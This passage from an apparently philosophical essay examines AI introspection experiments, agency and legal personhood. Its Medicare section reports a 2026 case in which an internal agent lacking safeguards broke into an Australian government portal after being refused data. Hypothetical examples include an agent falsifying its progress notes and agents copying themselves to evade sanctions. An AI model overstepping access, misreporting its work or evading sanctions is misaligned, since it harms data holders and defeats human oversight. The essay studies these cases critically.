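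This weakens the claim that the models detect injections as such. Singh and colleagues concede that the models may still be able to introspect, since a system could monitor its thoughts without knowing where they came from. They also couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. In a related test, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text frequently report an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

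A model can also detect an injection without knowing which concept was injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the most effective layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 percent, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than about 14 percent of the time at any layer. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

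Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may register that something has affected them and then make up a plausible story about what it was. Their controls also give reason for caution. In 29 percent of trials with an injection at one of the better layers, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of those reports, but it probably explains some of them.

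*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works in another open model, Gemma3-27B. Some components respond to many kinds of injections and suppress later components that otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported injections about equally often whether or not there were any. Afterward, it detected 10.8 percent of fairly weak injections, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms to 7.3 percent, so the model could evidently detect more than it normally reported. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise identifies separate components that influence whether a model reports a change and where in the text it locates the change.

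These results make it unlikely that the reports are pure invention. Yet Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no introspective ability in eight open models. In more than 78,000 measurements, he either altered a model's internal states or only pretended to, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The models scored about 0.5007, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. In two of them, he could detect the change himself by applying a simple statistical test to the activations, with 95.8 and 75 percent accuracy. A model he trained specifically for the task scored almost 1.

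The studies don't contradict each other, because Ferrara's models were smaller than the ones that succeeded and he made different kinds of changes. But his results show that information can be present in a model without appearing in its reports. They also raise a difficulty for anyone who accepts Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, because even a correct report from the model may not qualify if an outsider with access to the activations can detect the change more reliably and with little computation.

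### From self-report to practical knowledge

Other researchers compare a model's reports with its later behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond in hypothetical situations, and found that each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour did. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making choices, and the models could then report these weights fairly accurately. This resembles knowing why one prefers something, which Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were bad at. But as Singh and colleagues note, the models may be reporting facts about themselves that they stored during training, rather than observing themselves choosing.

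Practical knowledge, in Anscombe's sense, is an agent's knowledge of what she is doing, and it guides her action, as a builder's knowledge that she is building a house guides her work. None of the above is yet knowledge of this kind. Someone who notices an injected thought notices something that happened to her, like a twinge in her knee. A system could therefore do badly at Lindsey's task and still have something like practical knowledge, or do well at it and have none.

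One of Lindsey's other experiments comes closer. He forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. When he injected the representation of bread into its activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread only after the answer, did not have this effect. The model therefore used traces of what it had been about to say to judge whether it had meant a word. But it was judging a past output, and a false trace could mislead it, much as a swapped photograph misled Johansson's participants.

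Anscombe's shopper suggests a more direct test for the bakery's agent. Suppose its notes say that it is copying all 900 files, but it finds only 860 on the new site. If it goes back for the other 40, it treats the notes as the shopper treats his list, whereas if it changes the notes to "copied 860 files" and stops, it treats them as the detective treats his record. Agents that write software often respond as the shopper does, by running tests on a program and correcting it when it fails. On Schwenkler's account, a large part of practical knowledge is using a conception of what one is doing to guide how it goes, and such agents do at least something similar.

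Velleman's theory also fits language models surprisingly well, perhaps too well. He thinks an intention is an expectation that helps to make itself true. When an agent writes "Next I will back up the database", the model continues from text that includes that sentence, which makes a backup more likely. But writing "I keep making mistakes" could also make mistakes more likely, and nobody would call that an intention to make them. Bratman's objection that Velleman's mechanism applies to too many beliefs is therefore even harder to answer for a system that works by continuing text. To count as practical knowledge, the sentence about the backup has to lead the agent to find the database, check the copy and try again if the copy fails.

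### Agents already, or not yet?

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current systems have genuine agency, even the basic kind they attribute to a bacterium. They argue that designers fix the systems' objectives, and that the systems cannot learn from what happens as they run and have no body through which to engage with their surroundings. In their view, full autonomy also requires capacities such as setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options and questioning one's values. They leave open the possibility that future systems could be agents without being conscious.

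The point about learning is weaker against an agent that runs in a loop than against a chatbot that answers one question. If one host rejects the bakery's payment, the agent can record this and try another host, although the underlying model stays the same. The point about objectives also needs care, since the bacterium's goals came from evolution and nobody chooses to feel hunger. Formosa and colleagues can reply that the bacterium's goals keep the bacterium itself alive, but then their argument depends mostly on metabolism.

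Their argument about questioning values is stronger. They compare current systems to people with an oppressive upbringing, who have absorbed values from others, but say the systems cannot critically revise those values. A model can produce criticism of its instructions and may refuse to follow them. But people who reject a value they grew up with usually live differently afterward, while the bakery agent's conclusions about its values are lost with the text unless someone keeps the notes or retrains the model.

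Patrick Butlin defends a more generous view in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024). In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which outputs lead to good results. Butlin argues that such systems can be minimal agents. He also argues that those that use a model of their surroundings to compare possible futures can act for reasons in a modest sense. Developers now train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, but this alone doesn't show that a model compares possible futures when it recommends a host.

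According to Fourie, Leonard Dung describes agency in terms of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The bakery's agent might do well on efficacy and planning but badly on autonomy. Much of the disagreement is then about how much of each a system needs to count as an agent. Formosa and colleagues could accept this description of what the bakery's system can do and still not call it an agent.

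Fourie's typology classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. He considers three of them conventional, three contested and two controversial. An AI system that counted as an individual agent in its own right would fall under one of the controversial types. The typology helps separate legal from moral questions, but it leaves out any being that makes plans without being a moral or legal agent. A raven that saves a tool for tomorrow and the bakery's software may both be such beings.

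### Which thing is the agent?

So far "the agent" has meant the whole system that moves the website, but the term could refer to something else. Perrier and Bennett argue that before asking whether something plans, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, recognise it as the same thing later in a run and across runs, and describe it without contradiction. They think language-model agents struggle to meet any of these conditions.

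One candidate is the model, the fixed set of numbers. Thousands of people may use copies of it at once. If Amina and Boris each start a run, and one run chooses the first host while the other chooses the second, the model would have inconsistent intentions. But it would be odd to call this irrational, since neither run has any information about the other. The model also doesn't change during the night, so it cannot hold a decision made at midnight.

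The running system, which includes the program and the notes, can hold a decision, and that decision may even survive a change of model. If the program switched to another developer's model, the new model could read the notes and carry on, much as a company's plan can survive the departure of everyone who made it. Perrier and Bennett object that this kind of persistence depends on how someone selects and edits the text. That is true, but companies also depend on their files, and a forged set of minutes could change what a company does next. The important difference is that a company's files normally have readers who understand them, while it is disputed whether a model understands the notes.

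A third candidate is the character that appears in the text. Developers train models to write as a helpful assistant, and Shanahan has suggested thinking of a model's dialogue as role play. The character a model writes as somewhat affects its self-reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected injections best when it answered as the assistant. When it had to write a story about an AI, or continue a dialogue between a researcher and an AI, it tended to report injections that had not happened. But the character cannot itself move a website, and a backup it promises is made only if a program carries it out.

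The running system is the best candidate for the planner, because it contains both the decision and the means to carry it out. Self-knowledge is more complicated, because the model has to run again to answer if Amina asks in the morning why the agent chose this host. If the full text of the night's work survives, the model can recompute the states that led to the choice, and Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests that some models use such states. If only a summary survives, the model knows no more than Amina could learn by reading it.

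## Can artificial systems be responsible, or be persons?

Suppose the bakery's agent closed the old hosting account while the new site was still missing 40 files that held the orders for two weddings. When Amina asks what happened, the agent writes that it should have counted the files first and that it is sorry. A careful employee might write the same. But the couples want someone to answer for the lost orders, and would probably not accept the software's apology in place of Amina's.

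People who think the apology is empty disagree about what is missing. Perhaps the system feels nothing, or does not grasp that it was the one that closed the account, or does not stand by anything it writes. Engineers might fix some of these defects but not others.

### Does responsibility require consciousness?

One argument is that every condition for moral agency requires consciousness. A moral agent must be able to form intentions, weigh reasons and understand that some acts are wrong, and on this view only something that has experiences can do any of these. A system without experiences could therefore behave exactly like a good employee and still not be a moral agent. If the argument is right, we can't say whether machines can be responsible until we know whether they can be conscious.

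Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, reply with a distinction from Ned Block. A mental state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. They argue that responsibility requires only access consciousness. A driver who gets home safely while thinking about something else has still kept track of pedestrians. If she had hit one because she was too distracted, people would rightly have blamed her.

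The example shows that people can be responsible for things they do without paying attention. But the driver is conscious, so her case doesn't show that something that had never felt anything could be responsible. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also hold that wrongdoers deserve blame, and they count guilt among the feelings blame involves. If a system cannot feel guilt, it is unclear how it could get what it deserves. One could answer, as Björnsson and Hess did for companies, that a state with the same effects as guilt is enough. Consciousness therefore seems to matter more for deserving to suffer for wrongdoing than for knowingly doing wrong.

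### Knowing that one is the doer

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller find that a machine could in principle satisfy almost everything in the two usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. For control, they require something like Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness to reasons. A machine faced with a drowning swimmer has to detect that someone needs help, and then respond. It needs no special detector, because people recognise the need from shouts and waving arms, which a machine can also detect.

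To meet the knowledge condition, an agent must be aware of what she is doing, whether it is right or wrong, what its consequences are and what else she could do. Machines already predict consequences and compare options. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that, to tell right from wrong, a machine needs only a function that labels each action in given circumstances as permissible or not, and the ability to correct that function from feedback. This seems insufficient, because a machine could sort acts correctly without understanding why a victim's pain matters, just as a colour-blind driver can obey a traffic light without seeing its colours.

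They think the real difficulty is an agent's awareness of its own action. In their example, Marta takes a substance that changes the colour of a person's nose if they have COVID-19. Her nose changes colour, but she can't see this in the bad light, so she sets off for the cinema thinking she is healthy. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she learns that some Marta is doing wrong, but not that she herself is. They think she is not responsible until she is in a position to think "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19". Philosophers call such first-person thoughts *de se*.

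No amount of impersonal information seems to be enough for a thought of this kind. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine the robots C3PO and R2D2 knowing every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. C3PO could know all this and still not know which robot it is.

A language model's use of "I" is weak evidence that it has first-person thoughts, because it learned the word from human texts. Its behaviour is better evidence. Suppose the bakery's new site slows down at night, and the agent finds that one visitor is requesting hundreds of pages a minute. It prepares to block the visitor, notices that the address belongs to its own testing program, and stops the tests instead. The agent has used this information much as a person looking for the source of a mess uses the discovery that she is making it herself.

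Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, would require more than this. She argues that being aware of oneself as the agent of an action requires a minimal self, meaning a sense, present in any experience, that the experience is one's own. If Eva throws a cricket ball through a shop window without being aware that she is throwing it, a recording of the throw might make her partly liable in law, but Farina thinks it would be unreasonable to blame her morally.

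Farina notes that philosophers usually connect this sense of ownership with having a living body. She considers an artificial stingray that Harvard scientists made from engineered tissue in 2016, which could swim toward a light. The stingray shows that engineers can build with living material, but following a light is no evidence of a sense of ownership. She also admits that this sense seems to require phenomenal consciousness. If she is right, the argument about being the doer depends on the argument about consciousness after all.

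Sebastián has argued elsewhere that basic first-person representation comes from the role a state plays in how a system maintains itself. If so, a machine that maintained itself might have this kind of representation, and we would not need to assume anything about consciousness first. The bakery's agent does not maintain itself, since Amina pays for the computing and can stop it whenever she likes.

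### Standing by what one says

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be responsible because they cannot commit themselves to anything. To make a commitment, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22 °C means something only to the people who use it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's sentences are like that reading. A program often picks words partly at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs may give opposite answers without anyone having changed their mind.

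Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. But a program can instead always pick the most probable continuation, and nobody would think this made the model more or less responsible. So the argument has to rest on the claim that the outputs mean nothing to the system.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in a brain or in anything else. They can say that the calculation of probabilities is only one level of description, just as a person making a promise can also be described purely in terms of nerve impulses. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. That is true, but most functionalists also care about how the system is organised inside. They would ask whether anything in it does what a commitment does in a person.

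Suppose the bakery's agent writes to Amina, "I will keep the old account open until Friday." If this is a commitment, the agent should refuse to close the account on Wednesday to save money, look for a remedy if the host closes it early, and accept that Amina has a complaint if it forgets. A running system with good notes could do all of this. Keshet points out that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. This is good evidence that the model has no settled view about promises, but weaker evidence that the running system isn't committed to this one, since the system may stick to it all week.

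Still, someone who breaks her word normally has something to lose, such as a friend's trust or her opinion of herself. The agent's notes may record that Amina is annoyed, but nothing suggests that her annoyance matters to the agent. Functionalists would have to find a state that plays the role of caring about such losses too, and producing the sentence "I am sorry" is not enough.

### Are machines like companies?

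Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, tries to avoid questions about inner life by comparing artificial agents with groups. The law gives companies rights and duties, although they are not human. She argues that if artificial agents meet the same conditions as companies, it would be inconsistent to refuse them similar rights.

She starts with rationality, by which she means conduct that fits some sensible line of reasoning, whatever happens inside the agent. A working thermostat would fail this test if it registered 15 °C, had a target of 25 °C and cooled the room to 10 °C. To have rights, an agent must also interact with others, be fit to be held responsible, and be able to take part in a system of mutual obligations. Following List and Pettit, she calls an agent with this last ability a person.

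For responsibility, Laukyte uses the three conditions that List and Pettit apply to groups. A military robot that comes across a child about to shoot at civilians faces a morally significant choice, whatever its program takes into account. She argues that the robot can also have control, because its designers no more deprive it of control than a person's neurons deprive her of hers. This comparison is weak because designers, unlike neurons, have plans for the robot. But employers also have plans for their staff, who can still be responsible for what they do.

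Laukyte admits that the other condition, the ability to judge what is at stake morally, is the hardest for a machine to meet. A company can meet it because its members can. The ferry company's managers could understand why its captains asked for warning lights, but the robot has no members to understand anything for it. Laukyte replies that nothing in principle prevents machines from developing this ability, and that meanwhile we can interpret their behaviour as if they had it. She may well be right that machines could develop it. Today's language models can explain why shooting a child is terrible much better than any machine could in 2017. But interpreting machines as if they had the ability doesn't help us decide whether one deserves blame, because that depends on whether it understood what it was doing.

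### Three conditions for being a person

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward (2025) draws on Locke, Frankfurt and Dennett to propose three necessary conditions for personhood: agency, theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others) and self-awareness. He finds the evidence on whether language models met these conditions as of early 2025 "surprisingly inconclusive".

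| Condition | What it requires | What Ward finds |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Adapting to many settings in pursuit of coherent goals | Models perform a wide range of tasks, but irrelevant details in a prompt can affect what they do |
| Theory of mind | Beliefs about others' beliefs, and using them to communicate | Models sometimes do better than people on psychological tests, but wording and training affect the scores |
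| Knowledge about itself | Knowing facts such as which model it is | Models do better than chance but much worse than people |
| Self-location | Knowing that a fact applies to itself, and acting on it | Models show some related abilities |
| Introspection | Learning about itself from internal information | Models can predict some of their own behaviour |
| Self-reflection | Evaluating its own goals and changing them as a result | He knows of no tests |

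Psychologists designed many of these tests for children, which is part of the difficulty. A four-year-old who predicts that Sally will look for her marble where she left it has probably never read about the experiment, but a language model may have been trained on hundreds of descriptions of it, so its correct answer is weaker evidence that it has the ability being tested. Ward also counts a system as an agent to the extent that describing it as having beliefs and goals is useful, which will not satisfy anyone who wants to know whether it really has them.

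The later experiments with injected concepts add some evidence about introspection, but none about the last row of the table. That row, which may be the most important, is the closest match to the critical reflection that Ferrero lists.

Ward suggests that if AI systems are persons, it may be wrong to try to control them. But a four-month-old baby has rights without meeting any demanding definition of a person. Likewise, we would have moral obligations to a machine that could suffer, even if it failed every test in the table.

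### The responsibility gap

If machines cannot yet be responsible, someone else may have to be responsible for what they do. People normally hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker when it does not. For example, a driver is to blame for a crash caused by speeding, but the carmaker is to blame if the cause was badly fitted brakes. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to hold either the operator or the maker responsible when a machine goes on learning in use. Nobody can predict or sufficiently control what such a machine will do, so no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility, and neither does the machine. He called this the responsibility gap.

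Some critics of the argument deny that unpredictability excuses anyone. The owner of a half-trained dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but she can predict that it may bite someone, so she is to blame if she lets it loose in a playground. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that because people usually set a machine's goals, supervise it and can switch it off, we should see its behaviour as part of a collaboration in which people are in charge. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a responsibility gap would be a problem. If a harm is nobody's fault, as when lightning strikes a house, we can still compensate the victims.

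Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied to some of these points in 2021 by distinguishing four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody who is to blame, nobody who can explain a decision, nobody who has to account for it to the public, and nobody who sees it as their job to prevent the next accident. Compensation does not close the last three gaps. A hospital that promptly pays a patient after a machine misreads her scan still owes her an explanation, which it may not be able to give.

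### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case illustrates these gaps. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

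OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing a vast number of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at the agency that runs Medicare, where nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon.

On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He began with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He then conceded that this had been a mistake and that it is better to warn people early with partial information.

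That exchange is a fairly complete example of answerability. The inquiry demanded a reason, Kwon gave one, and he accepted that it did not justify what the company had done. The agent could not have answered in his place. Another run of the same model could have written an explanation of the break-in, but only from the surviving records, and it could not have changed how OpenAI reports incidents.

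Matthias's argument applies at most to the break-in, not to the delay, because people at OpenAI decided when to write to the Australian government. Kwon called the break-in accidental, and probably nobody at OpenAI foresaw that the agent would attack this portal. But OpenAI had given a capable agent a research task and access to the internet without the usual safeguards. The company could have foreseen that the agent might try to get round a barrier somewhere, as the dog's owner can foresee a bite.

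It is harder to say whether the agent itself met any of the conditions for responsibility. When one institution refused it data, it tried another, so it was persistent and flexible. Whether it was also receptive to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense depends on whether it would have stopped if, for example, its instructions had said the data were confidential. The published timeline doesn't show whether it would have.

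### What the law says

Legislators have so far mostly kept responsibility with people and companies. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other ways of dealing with harm by robots, eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who provide and use such systems. A revised directive on defective products treats software as a product whose manufacturer can be liable, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

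Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and all three also excluded animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or running companies. It would also declare them non-sentient, although a legislature can't decide whether a system is sentient the way it can decide who may own property.

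California dealt with liability more directly. According to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 13 October 2025 that stops the developer of an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that the law has been in force since January 2026 and also covers anyone who modified or used the system. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. The law therefore blocks the simplest version of Matthias's argument, that the machine's autonomy is itself an excuse, but still allows a version based on what people could predict.

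In October the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare break-in had broken any law. It was also considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

### Personhood as a tool

All these laws assume that there is a person or company to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. They expect cases where no owner can be found to become common, because owners may also hide behind anonymous companies or decentralised networks.

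"A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" proposes that we stop asking what a person really is and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical purposes. Societies can assign some parts of the bundle without the others, so an AI system could make contracts and pay damages even if it had no vote and nobody thought it was conscious. This goes further than Kurki's distinction between active and passive legal persons, since it allows many different bundles.

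Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come forward to pay, a court can have the ship sold. Nobody has to believe the ship did wrong. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's money or withdraw its permission to operate.

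Another proposal draws on Roman law, in which an owner could give an enslaved person a fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The law could require an AI agent to have a similar fund, or insurance, before it can trade.

The Roman example also shows the main danger, which is that owners could escape liability for what their agents do. Suppose a company gives its agent a fund of €10,000 and the agent causes a loss of €60,000. If the company owes no more than the fund, the victim loses €50,000, while the company keeps whatever the agent had earned for it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons in this way. Leibo and colleagues want to sanction the AI itself mainly where nobody can find an owner. But if that rule made it cheaper for owners to hide than to pay, more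 of them would hide. Compulsory insurance, with a named person liable for any agent that runs without it, would prevent some of this evasion, though not for an agent whose origin nobody can trace.

The proposal could work as a legal device in the same way as the Whanganui River's legal status, without settling what an AI system is. It is less convincing as a general theory of personhood, because the objection from slavery to the view that responsibility is only a status also applies to it.

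### What would punishing a machine achieve?

Leibo and colleagues give several purposes for sanctions: to deter, to satisfy people's wish for justice, to remove a faulty system and to reform it. Removal and reform make sense for current machines. OpenAI could stop using the model that broke into the portal, or train it to leave such barriers alone. But people also recall faulty brakes and train dogs. These measures belong to what Strawson calls the objective attitude and involve no blame.

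Deterrence requires more of the machine. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with property would have something to lose, and so a reason to behave. This could work for a system that expects the loss and adjusts its plans to avoid it, whether or not it feels anything. It probably wouldn't work for the bakery's agent, which owns nothing and won't remember the fine on its next run unless someone records it in the agent's notes.

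A sanction also has to reach the right target. Stopping one run of a model would leave thousands of others running, while deleting the model would also stop runs that had done nothing wrong. An agent might evade the sanction by copying itself and getting new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes an indebted company and opens another under a new name. Leibo and colleagues discuss preventing this with registers, deposits and records of which agent created which. Such measures would make it easier to trace an agent to the people behind it, and a court that has found those people has less need to punish the agent.

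Satisfying the wish for justice is the least promising reason to hold an artificial system responsible. John Danaher argued in 2016 that when a robot does serious harm, people will want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it. They might feel better if a court ordered the robot's software deleted. But if the software cannot suffer or understand why anyone is angry with it, deleting it is not retribution, and their satisfaction is based on a mistake. The deletion could also distract people from asking who decided to deploy the robot.

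Blame has a use besides punishment, because telling someone that she did wrong can lead her to see it and put it right. If Amina tells the agent that it has lost two couples' orders, it may search the old host's backups, recover the files and add a check to its notes. That is a useful response to criticism, which a thermometer couldn't give. Amina still has to phone the couples, because she let the agent close the account overnight without checking its work, and her bakery promised them a cake.
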